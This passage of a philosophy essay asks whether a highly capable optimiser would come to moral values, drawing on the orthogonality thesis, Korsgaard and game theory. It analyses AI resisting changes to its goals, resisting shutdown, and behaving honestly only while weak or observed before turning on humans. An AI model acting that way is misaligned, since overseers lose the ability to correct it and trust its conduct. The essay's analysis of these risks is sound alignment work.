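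Their code is about life, death and sacrifice, so it passes the content test. They apply it to everyone and suffer terribly for it, so it passes the form test. It also holds their society together. The tribes have fought no wars since the supporters of science went to war with everyone who rejected it and killed them all, though they still execute heretics. The children get no benefit from this peace, even though they can speak and so could presumably join an agreement. *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, by the science-fiction writer Peter Watts, calls the civilisation "undeniably moral", which is right in the descriptive sense.

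The last case is a human sect that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines in an essay from his series on "otherness" and control. Its members mostly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They store the paperclips on their own property, and they are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law. Carlsmith contrasts them with the paperclip maximiser, which would take everyone else's atoms as well. He thinks a key part of being nice is giving other people's preferences some weight for their own sake.

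The table gives the result of each test, with "yes" meaning that the case counts as a morality.

| Case | Content | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble-sorters' standard for heaps | No | Yes | No |
| Paperclip maximiser's goal | No | No | No |
| Natural selection | No | No | No |
| Babyeaters' code | Yes | Yes | Yes, among adults |
| Rules of conduct of the humans-who-like-paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

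The accounts disagree only about the pebble-sorters. Pebble-sorting counts as a morality only by the form test, and it is very nearly the kind of example that Foot used against that test. It differs from her hand-clasping example mainly in having a longer history and better arguments behind it. Hare could insist that it is a morality, but then "morality" would describe only how seriously the pebble-sorters take their heaps. It seems better to say that they have ideals, and perhaps a compulsion, but that their standard for heaps isn't a morality, even if the whole species shares it, argues about it and would die for it.

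The last row of the table concerns the sect's rules of conduct, not its love of paperclips. That love would fail all three tests, since the members treat it as a hobby and don't expect others to share it. But it doesn't stop them from behaving well. Carlsmith then imagines that they lawfully become the most powerful group on Earth and still keep to the rules while turning most of the future's resources into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing people and taking what they have.

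So a strange terminal value doesn't by itself rule out moral conduct. But Carlsmith's example is limited evidence about pebble-sorters, because his people have ordinary human kindness as well as their love of paperclips. A pebble-sorter values only its heaps, so any good conduct would have to come from that value.

### Moral Twin Earth

If pebble-sorting isn't a morality, that supports Yudkowsky's view that the villagers and the pebble-sorter are talking about different subjects. A well-known thought experiment seems to count against this view.

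The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment builds on an earlier one by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes both. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". If a visitor from Earth says "that isn't water" and a local says "yes, it is", they can both be right, because their words refer to different substances. Richard Boyd, a defender of moral realism, proposed that moral words get their reference in a similar way. Roughly, "right" refers to whichever natural property regulates how people use the word.

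The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that people on Earth apply "right" to whatever produces the most happiness overall, while their twins on another planet apply it to acts that they could will as a universal law. Otherwise both groups use the word in the same way. They use it in thinking about well-being, usually do what they judge to be right, and give that judgment great weight in their decisions. An Earthling says that it would be right to kill an innocent person to save many others, and a twin says that it wouldn't. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons read it, the two mean different things by "right", so both statements may be true even though the speakers seem to disagree.

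Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell a similar story about Martians. They argue that humans and Martians who learned each other's languages would translate each other's moral words and debate morality. They call a theory chauvinistic if it denies this, because it ties the meaning of moral words too closely to one group's standards. They also apply the argument to two humans. Putnam thought the state should pay for schools and welfare, while his colleague Robert Nozick thought such spending morally impermissible. If their standards differ fundamentally, the theory implies that they meant different things by the same moral words.

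Yudkowsky's theory is open to the same charge, since it too lets the speaker's values fix what "right" refers to. Väyrynen offers a partial defence of Boyd that could also help Yudkowsky. If further reasoning would lead the inhabitants of the two planets to agree, Boyd can say that they meant the same thing all along. This is less clear if further reasoning would make their views diverge without any bias or bad luck.

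The pebble-sorters aren't much like the moral twins, however. Väyrynen points out that we sense a disagreement with the twins largely because the word plays the same practical role on both planets. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, describe a people who call an action "right" only if it gives the heart and lungs a good workout, and "permissible" if it involves going to the gym. These people seem to be talking only about exercise. The pebble-sorters are an intermediate case, because "p-right" guides their lives as "right" guides people's lives, but they don't use it to think about anyone's well-being. Moral Twin Earth therefore doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about them. It is a stronger objection to his view of the Babyeaters, who use their word for "good" to think about love, death and duty. When a Babyeater calls eating children good, most people would want to say that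 it is mistaken, not that it is talking about something else.

Elliott and Isserow add that people can really disagree even if they mean different things by their words. Suppose a stranger says that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". His listener has misunderstood him, but she still disagrees with him about torturing anyone who can talk. If "torture" had meant "play with" in his language, they would not have disagreed. Elliott and Isserow think the moral twins really disagree too, because they hold conflicting beliefs about what people have most reason to do, whatever "right" means on each planet.

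The villagers and the pebble-sorter in the valley might also disagree about reasons. The villagers think that the pebble-sorter has more reason to spare them than to dig. If it thinks the opposite, at least one side is wrong. Yudkowsky could reply that the pebble-sorter believes only that it has more *p-reason* to dig, which the villagers can accept. That reply works only if the two sides don't share a meaning of "reason", and many philosophers think they do.

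## Whether better reasoning would lead an optimiser to moral values

The pebble-sorters believed that any clever enough machine would come to prefer correct heaps. Many people similarly expect that a mind much better than any human at reasoning would see that it morally ought to spare the villagers, and so would spare them. If they are right, making a dangerous pebble-sorter more intelligent would eventually make it safe. If they are wrong, it would become better at digging for pebbles without becoming any safer.

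### Reason and desire

The classic argument that better reasoning would not lead an optimiser to moral values comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason finds out what is true, including which actions lead to which results, but can't by itself make anyone want a result. It can remove a desire only by correcting a belief that the desire depends on. For example, an optimiser that wants to sort pebbles into correct heaps could lose interest in a valley if a survey found only clay there, but its desire for correct heaps doesn't depend on any belief about the world.

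Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, turns Hume's thought into a dilemma. Suppose a pebble-sorter gives up heaps and starts to care about the villagers. If it had a reason, heaps must have fallen short by some standard it already accepted, and that standard was its real terminal value. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary, as though a falling rock had scrambled its values, so it didn't learn anything. Either way, it seems nobody can learn a new terminal value.

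The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal value, fits Hume's view well. But Bostrom points out that it could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A pebble-sorter might have a passion for heaps strong enough to overpower such beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without forming them. Or it might work so differently from a human brain that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires, and still steer the world towards heaps.

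### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in more detail. He admits that it is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if its goal would take five planets to write down. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to manage, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

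Armstrong's first step concerns minds that could exist in theory. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that can pursue any measurable goal about as well as any agent could, though no real computer could run it. Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a second agent that would pursue the same goal and could exist in the physical world. If the first agent wanted prime heaps, it would design the best real pebble-sorter it could.

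Anyone who denies that a highly intelligent pebble-sorter could exist has to say that every route to one would fail. They have to say that neither evolution nor any kind of training could produce one, and that a human society couldn't build one even with a million years, huge resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy everyone if it failed. They also have to deny that a rich human society could organise itself to make pebble heaps of prime size, which is hard to believe, since societies have organised themselves to do less sensible things.

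The second step is to consider what people could build if they could build machines as capable as themselves. Human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a machine could presumably copy any of them. People also work hard at things they don't care about, for money or out of fear. Armstrong suggests building a machine with two parts, one of which threatens the other. The threatened part is as capable as a person and wants above all to survive. The other part only has to count correct heaps, and it erases the first if the count falls. The machine as a whole then sorts pebbles with human-level intelligence.

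The third step extends this to machines more intelligent than people. Opponents usually claim that all such machines would converge on one of a small set of goals. Armstrong replies that builders who wanted a different goal would try to prevent this, so the convergence would have to happen even when builders expected it and tried to stop it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A pebble-sorter of ordinary intelligence could ask the oracle which of its plans would produce the most correct heaps and then carry out that plan, so the two together would amount to a superintelligent pebble-sorter.

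The oracle is the most persuasive part of the argument. Knowing where the gravel is doesn't seem to require caring what anyone does with it, though an opponent could say that a real oracle would have moral values of its own and would refuse to help. The opponent may be right that a pebble-sorter with an adviser isn't a single mind, and that a single mind with so much understanding would change its values, but the pair would still dig up the valley. Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of minds that people could actually build, and doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for them.

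### Why an optimiser would protect its goals

Bostrom gives another reason to expect an optimiser to keep its values. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to stop anyone from changing them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

Suppose someone offers the pebble-sorter a drug that would make it care about the villagers as well as about heaps. It expects to build 1,000 correct heaps without the drug and 600 with it. It may foresee that it would be glad afterwards to have taken the drug. But when it makes the choice, it still cares only about heaps, so it refuses. It would refuse to give away its shovel for the same reason, since either would mean building fewer correct heaps.

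An agent may sometimes have reason to change its terminal values. Others may refuse to deal with it unless they can see that it has adopted keeping its word as a terminal value, so the change might serve its existing goals. Arguments from mutual advantage start from cases like this. An agent may also have a terminal value that concerns its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a case in which a more powerful machine kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser obeys, but will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Its terminal value changes, but moral reasoning plays no part in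 the decision.

Goal protection works best for an agent that knows what its goal is. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The pebble-sorters in Yudkowsky's story likewise can't say what makes a heap correct. If one of Biko's followers had protected its belief that a heap of 91 was correct from every argument, it would have been protecting a mistake. So a sensible pebble-sorter has to stay open to some arguments about its own goal, and that openness might lead it to moral values.

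### Petersen on goals that an agent has to learn

Petersen thinks better reasoning would lead an optimiser to moral values. He starts from the premise that any fairly complex goal leaves questions open. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible needs to know whether staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to hold paper count as paperclips. Its builders can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn part of its own goal.

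Hume's dilemma seems to make it impossible for an agent to reason about its final aims. Petersen's second premise is that an agent can do so by adjusting its beliefs and aims until they cohere. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a further goal. People do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, he seems to have learned something, though it is hard to say whether he found a better goal or only a better way to be happy.

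The remaining premises extend coherence from an agent's own goals to other people's. A coherent agent makes plans that its later selves will carry out. A machine that can copy itself will find no sharp distinction between a later self and a separate successor with the same goal. It should then recognise that it is also a successor, and that what its makers wanted bears on what it should want. They wanted paperclips to hold paper, and they would have to be alive to use them. Its makers are themselves successors of others, and the machine finds no sharp distinction between their goals and everyone else's. It therefore tries to make all these goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

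A pebble-sorter does have some questions to settle, such as whether a boulder is a pebble, but it can settle them without asking what the villagers want. Whether the later premises hold depends on where the pebble-sorter came from. If the villagers had built it to decorate their valley, learning why might stop it from burying them. But the pebble-sorters in the story got their goal from earlier pebble-sorters, whose intentions were also about heaps. To give weight to what the villagers want, a pebble-sorter would have to accept that the goals of anyone connected to it in the right way should affect its own. It could learn everything about what the villagers want without accepting that, and its values would be no less coherent.

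Petersen gives his conclusion only about a 30% chance of being right. He also accepts that his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple goal that was specified exactly from the start. Making prime-numbered heaps of standard stones would be about as simple as a goal can be.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Some philosophers think coherence leads to morality even for an agent that has nothing to learn from its makers. Christine Korsgaard gives the best-known recent argument for this in *The Sources of Normativity*. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, divides the argument into three phases.

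In the first phase, Korsgaard argues that a free agent must act on a principle of its own rather than simply be moved by its desires. This doesn't yet amount to morality, as she admits, because an egoist who always acts on the principle of serving her own interests would meet the requirement. So would a pebble-sorter that acts on the principle of building correct heaps.

The second phase argues that all agents must value their own humanity. In this tradition, which goes back to Kant, "humanity" means the capacity to choose ends and act for reasons, so a pebble-sorter could have it. Stern gives one version of the argument like this:

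1. You can't act unless you take some impulse to be a reason to act.
2. You can't take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits some way in which you identify yourself, such as being a parent or a nurse. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. You can't adopt any particular practical identity unless you also adopt humanity as one.
4. You can't adopt humanity as a practical identity unless you value your humanity.
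5. So if you are an agent, you must value your humanity.

The third phase extends this to everyone else's humanity. Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language only they could understand. If a pebble-sorter's humanity gives it reasons, the villagers' humanity must give it reasons too.

The first premise of Korsgaard's argument might not hold for a pebble-sorter that never reflects on its impulses, though such a pebble-sorter might not be an agent in her sense. One that does reflect is more likely to object to valuing itself. Korsgaard explains in *Valuing Our Humanity* that people express the value they place on themselves when they treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing. This fits someone who wants a holiday, but not a pebble-sorter, which doesn't value heaps for its own benefit.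 John Skorupski, one of the critics Stern discusses, asks why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. A pebble-sorter could similarly think of itself as a worthless tool for making valuable heaps.

Korsgaard would answer that heaps can't have value on their own and must get it from the agent that values them. Stern thinks one form of the second phase of her argument succeeds on its own terms, but he says it relies heavily on her separate arguments against independent value. So the pebble-sorter would have to accept that heaps matter because it cares about them, and nothing in its love of heaps commits it to that.

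Even a pebble-sorter that accepted this would still have to accept the third phase, which critics have attacked most. Skorupski points out that other people can understand an egoist's reasons, and agree that they are reasons *for the egoist*, without being moved by them. Similarly, the villagers' humanity could give them reasons that the pebble-sorter fully understands but doesn't share.

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard illustrated the general objection with an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who aims to maximise suffering and whose values are perfectly coherent. Sharon Street, another American philosopher, uses this Caligula and other "ideally coherent eccentrics" to argue that what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that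 any normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Street and Korsgaard are both constructivists, but Korsgaard thinks that being an agent commits everyone to morality, while Street thinks it doesn't, and that a Caligula who reasoned perfectly might have no reason to give up his aim.

Describing a coherent Caligula doesn't prove that he could exist. Korsgaard can insist that he contradicts himself, but then she has to say where. Caligula could value his own humanity as much as she wants him to and still torture other people, so the contradiction could only come from the third phase. The pebble-sorter needs even less defence than Caligula, because it takes no interest in what anyone feels.

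### Müller and Cannon on reasoning about goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, their term for skill at achieving given goals. But they think a mind that surpassed humans at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

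Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about such machines imagine it realising that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and use the money to bribe its opponent, but they never imagine it realising that some things matter more than Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first kind of realisation and not the second. They ask why a machine that can see that a bank is relevant to Go couldn't also see that it should reflect on its goals. They add that people who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could think about that goal and revise it.

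Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, though he thinks it is an open question how often it would. He doubts that reflection would change them. A paperclip maximiser can judge whether ecosystems are a better goal than paperclips only by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the Go machine uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins", then keeping a promise isn't better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and a clever machine won't conclude that it is.

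That reply relies heavily on the machine using "better" in its own sense, and Häggström has a stronger one. If "better" means something unrelated to Go, such as less suffering overall, the machine can agree that killing everyone would be worse and still ask why it should care. A pebble-sorter is in the same position when it agrees that digging up the valley is wrong but not p-wrong.

Müller and Cannon are right that reflection changes people, but people care about many things. Someone who grew up counting sand would still get hungry, feel lonely and enjoy music, and any of these might make a life of counting seem poor. A pebble-sorter has no second value to weigh against sorting pebbles. For reflection to change it, the pebble-sorter would have to accept, as many philosophers do, that a goal can be better or worse by a standard that isn't already among its values, and that it should follow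 that standard.

### The moral realist's argument

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, a mind that is good at finding truths might find these too. Häggström points out that the argument needs three premises together:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent mind that knew them would act on them.

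He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if it holds, his argument about goal protection mostly fails, because that argument assumes that a superintelligent mind could have a stable goal of making paperclips.

Realists often argue from an example by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. On Tuesday itself, he minds the pain as much as anyone. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a fully rational person would realise that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. It also argues that a mind far more intelligent than any human would likewise see that some aims are irrational.

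Street offers another explanation for why the man seems irrational. Petersen reports that Street imagines a woman called Hortense, who schedules painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks irrational because her plans conflict with what she will want on Tuesday. Street then describes someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but stays calm about it. Petersen agrees that this person could be coherent, because he always avoids distress and feels none on Tuesdays.

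The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), accepts that a change of heart at midnight complicates the example. But he thinks there is another way to understand it, so realists needn't give it up. The example doesn't help them much with pebble-sorters, though, because a pebble-sorter wants the same thing every day. Anyone who thinks pebble-sorters are irrational needs some other reason.

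The second premise also faces a challenge from Street, which Chappell discusses in *Knowing What Matters*. Street argues that if moral facts don't cause anything and many different moralities are coherent, it would be a "striking coincidence" if human moral beliefs were true. Chappell grants that, without further information, we have no reason to expect an alien species to have got morality right. A realist can reply that numbers don't cause anything either, yet the pebble-sorters discovered that 1957 isn't prime. If people can know moral truths by thinking about them, an intelligent pebble-sorter might too.

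The pebble-sorter has the most reason to reject the third premise, though it has some appeal. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, observes that conclusions about what people should do, unlike scientific ones, ideally lead to action. If a man says he ought to visit his mother but never feels any inclination to go, his friends may doubt that he means it.

But the premise faces a difficulty over what "knowing" a moral truth involves. If it only means understanding the truth and having good grounds to believe it, the pebble-sorter can know that digging up the valley is wrong and still dig. If knowing a truth also requires being moved by it, the pebble-sorter doesn't know that digging is wrong, but this needn't make it worse at planning. Bostrom similarly says that a very intelligent agent might lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. Whether a being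 unmoved by moral reasons is still bound by them is a separate question.

Even if all three premises were true, the villagers might not be safe. Häggström notes that the true morality might be a form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure. A superintelligent mind that acted on it would turn everything it could, including people, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

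### Possible minds and likely minds

None of this shows that pebble-sorters are likely to exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who discuss AI risk move without justification from claiming that a highly intelligent mind could have any goal to claiming that it may well have a hostile one. Bostrom says that his thesis concerns what is possible, not how easy it would be to give a mind a particular goal. Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a small part of the range of possible goals, and offers his thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't give a mind the goals they want.

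Better reasoning might also rule out many goals without leading every mind to the same one. Häggström suggests picturing a mind's goal as a point that moves as the mind reflects and changes itself. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and it always ends at morality if the Tall Order is true. Between these extremes, it might have several possible resting places.

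The likelihood of a pebble-sorter also depends on how minds come about. Bostrom thinks an evolved alien would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, and if its species were social, it might also feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters presumably evolved too, which makes their single passion surprising. A machine with the same goal would be less surprising, since Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

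## How cooperation gives an optimiser reasons to behave morally

Even if no argument can change what a pebble-sorter wants, the villagers may be able to arrange things so that it gets more heaps by treating them decently. They would then be relying only on its desire for heaps, which is dependable.

### Trade between unlike values

Suppose a group of pebble-sorters and a group of farmers each own 50 units of pebbles and 50 units of land. The pebble-sorters care only about pebbles and the farmers only about land. If the pebble-sorters trade all their land for all the farmers' pebbles, each group doubles what it values, from 50 units to 100, without anyone producing anything or acting altruistically.

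The swap works because the groups want different things. Two groups of pebble-sorters with the same holdings would have nothing to exchange, since every pebble one gained would be a pebble the other lost. Each group gains more from the swap the more strongly it prefers its favourite good. The single-mindedness that makes pebble-sorters hard to sympathise with therefore also makes trade with them more valuable. Let *a* be the weight that each group gives to its favourite good, and 1 − *a* the weight it gives to the other. Before the swap, each group's holdings are worth 50*a* + 50(1 − *a*) = 50. Afterwards they are worth 100*a*, so each group gains 100*a* − 50. That is nothing if *a* is 0.5, 30 if it is 0.8 and 50 if it is 1.

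To keep trading, the pebble-sorters can't raid the farmers, because the farmers would then spend their time on fences and guards. They have to describe their land truthfully, because a farmer who has bought a swamp advertised as a meadow will buy elsewhere next time. And if the farmers deliver pebbles in spring for land they will receive in autumn, the pebble-sorters have to hand over the land as promised. The pebble-sorters therefore have reason to show restraint, be honest and keep promises even if they don't care about the farmers.

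However, agents who want different things may still need the same resources. In the valley, the gravel lies under the fields, so one side can't simply take the gravel and leave the fields to the other. A farmer and a pebble-sorter who are indifferent to each other's goals may also both need the same river.

### When neither side cares about the other's prize

If the two groups swap goods on the spot, each can keep its own until it sees the other's. Cooperating is harder when each must act without knowing what the other will do, as in the one-off exchange of gravel for medicine. Yudkowsky's essay "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" shows how little the two sides may then have to help them cooperate. These are the payoffs for humanity, which needs a cure, and for the being that wants only paperclips.

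| | Being cooperates | Being defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

People who fall out can often appeal to each other's sympathy or sense of honour, but Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has neither. He specifies that it would take no pleasure in its paperclips and feel no hurt if humanity betrayed it.

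Very little concern for human lives would be enough to change its choice. Suppose it valued a billion human lives as much as *c* paperclips. If humanity cooperated, the being would get 2 + 2*c* by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If humanity defected, it would get 3*c* by cooperating and 1 + *c* by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if *c* is more than a half, so a being that thought a billion lives were worth one paperclip would cooperate whatever humanity did. Humanity would have the same kind of reason to cooperate only if it valued a paperclip at more than half a billion lives, which nobody should.

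Neither side has any such concern, so cooperation has to benefit them in some other way. It can do so if they expect to meet again.

### Repeated dealings

Suppose the villagers and the pebble-sorter exchange gravel for medicine every month, with no fixed end. Each month's payoffs are the same as in the single exchange: T = 5 for defecting alone, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone. The villagers announce that they will leave gravel every month until the pebble-sorter fails to leave medicine, and never again after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

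Let *w* be the weight that the pebble-sorter gives to next month's heaps compared with this month's. It may be less than 1 because the pebble-sorter is impatient, or because the exchange might end before next month. If the pebble-sorter always cooperates, it gets

R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R/(1 − *w*).

If it defects now, it gets T this month and P in every later month, which comes to

T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).

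Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives R ≥ T − *w*T + *w*P, and rearranging that gives

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A pebble-sorter with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting. One with a weight of 0.3 gets about 4.3 by cooperating and 5.4 by defecting, so it defects. A patient pebble-sorter gains nothing by defecting later either, because it will face the same choice next month.

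The payoffs in Yudkowsky's table also give (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. So if humanity and the being expected at least an even chance of another meeting after each one, they could settle into saving two billion lives and making two paperclips every time.

The result depends on nobody knowing which meeting will be the last. If both sides know that the exchange will end after ten months, the villagers cannot carry out their threat afterwards, so both sides defect in the tenth month. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the ninth month, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

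Patience also doesn't guarantee that cooperation will begin. If the villagers never leave any gravel, the pebble-sorter's best option is to keep its medicine, however much it cares about the future. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of both points. When players are likely enough to meet again, they can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a stable outcome of the game played once. But unconditional defection in a prisoner's dilemma also remains stable.

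A pebble-sorter that never deals with the same village twice may still have a reason to behave well if villages talk to one another. Suppose that whenever it cheats, there is a probability *q* that all its later partners hear about it and refuse to cooperate. Cheating once gains it T − R but risks losing it R − P in every later exchange. With the same payoffs, it does at least as well by being honest if *w* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). This threshold is 0.5 if the news always spreads, 0.67 if it spreads half the time and 0.91 if it spreads one time in ten. If nobody will ever find out, reputation gives the pebble-sorter no reason to be honest.

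Gossip can also mislead. A village that refuses to trade with a known cheat looks like a cheat itself to anyone who hears only about the refusal. Reputation works well only if the villages know something about why others behaved as they did.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A grim trigger works poorly in real relationships because one late delivery ends the relationship for ever. In the early 1980s the American political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest average score won.

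The first tournament had 14 entries. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs. The matches in that tournament came in five lengths, averaging 151 rounds, and he didn't tell the players how long they would be.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outdo its opponent, and it is simple. It can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it defects only after its opponent has. It wins tournaments by scoring 3 points in many rounds of mutual cooperation, while more aggressive programs defect against each other and score 1.

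The program's surviving code returns the opponent's previous move. It has no concern for the other player or even for its own score, yet a stranger playing against it might well call it fair. A pebble-sorter could adopt the same rule once it noticed that the rule led to more heaps.

Tit for tat's success in Axelrod's second tournament depended on which other programs were playing. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Tit for tat won 63% of the time, and a more elaborate related program won 31%. But many entrants knew about the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat, so the field was unusually favourable to it.

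Tit-for-tat did less well when Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of coming out wrong. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Either player could end this by letting one defection go unpunished.

Tit for tat also fell behind in a much larger tournament with 272 strategies. Computers had produced most of the top strategies by trial and error. These strategies cooperated with one another but much less with low-ranking ones, and they seem to have won partly by exploiting weak players. Their success suggests that an optimiser has good reason to be fair to anyone who will retaliate, but also to look for players it can exploit without retaliation.

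### Unequal power

In the repeated game, the villagers can hurt the pebble-sorter as much as it can hurt them. Suppose instead that the two sides are dividing a valley worth 1 to each, and either can start a fight in which the winner takes everything. A side that wins with probability *p*, and loses *k* by fighting whether or not it wins, can expect *p* − *k* from a fight, so it will accept any peaceful share larger than that.

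If the sides are equally strong and each would lose 0.2 in a fight whether or not it won, each expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each between 0.3 and 0.7 to fighting. An equal split is one of these, and a pebble-sorter with no sense of fairness might settle on it because it is easy to agree on.

Now suppose that the pebble-sorter would win a fight with probability 0.98, and that fighting would do it 0.01 worth of harm. It expects 0.97 from a fight and won't accept less, which leaves at most 0.03 for the villagers. If fighting would still do them 0.2 worth of harm, they would expect 0.02 − 0.2 = −0.18 from it, so they would be better off giving up the valley and getting nothing in return.

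Fighting always wastes something, so two sides that agree about the odds of winning can both prefer some peaceful division to a fight. This gives the pebble-sorter a reason to avoid fighting but hardly any reason to be fair. The villagers might give up their homes without a fight and be grateful that it let them leave, yet most people would still say it had wronged them.

The villagers are in a stronger position if they are useful to the pebble-sorter. Suppose they know how to quarry, and the pebble-sorter would lose another 0.4 by killing them or driving them out. It then expects 0.98 − 0.01 − 0.4 = 0.57 from a fight, and the villagers can hope to keep up to 0.43. They might have work to trade even if the pebble-sorter were better than them at everything, because time it spends on one job is time it can't spend on another. But they lose this protection if the pebble-sorter can build machines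 that quarry with fewer resources and run them on the land that feeds the villagers.

Having different values from the stronger side doesn't always protect the weaker side. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica as a real example. The people there reportedly asked whether the Spaniards ate gold, since they couldn't see why else anyone would want it so badly. Both sides had a great deal to gain from trade because their values differed so much, but the Spaniards conquered them anyway.

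Changes in power are a further difficulty. Suppose the pebble-sorter and the villagers are equally strong today, but everyone expects the pebble-sorter's chance of winning to rise to 0.98 next year and its losses from fighting to fall to 0.01. It can promise the villagers half the valley for ever, but next year it could expect 0.97 from fighting and only 0.5 from keeping the promise. The villagers can foresee this. They can expect 0.3 if they fight now but no more than 0.03 if they wait, so they have a reason to attack the pebble-sorter even though it has never harmed them.

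A weak pebble-sorter's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave later. While it needs the villagers, it has good reason to be honest with them, at least when they might check.

### Beings with nothing to offer or threaten

Babies and beavers can't trade, retaliate or spread gossip, so a pebble-sorter with only the reasons considered so far would have no direct reason to spare them.

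The optimiser might have an indirect reason to keep the babies safe, because the villagers love them and can include them in the bargain. But the babies' safety would depend on how much the villagers care about them and on the villagers' bargaining power. Villagers who can keep only 3% of the valley may have to choose between protecting the beavers and feeding themselves.

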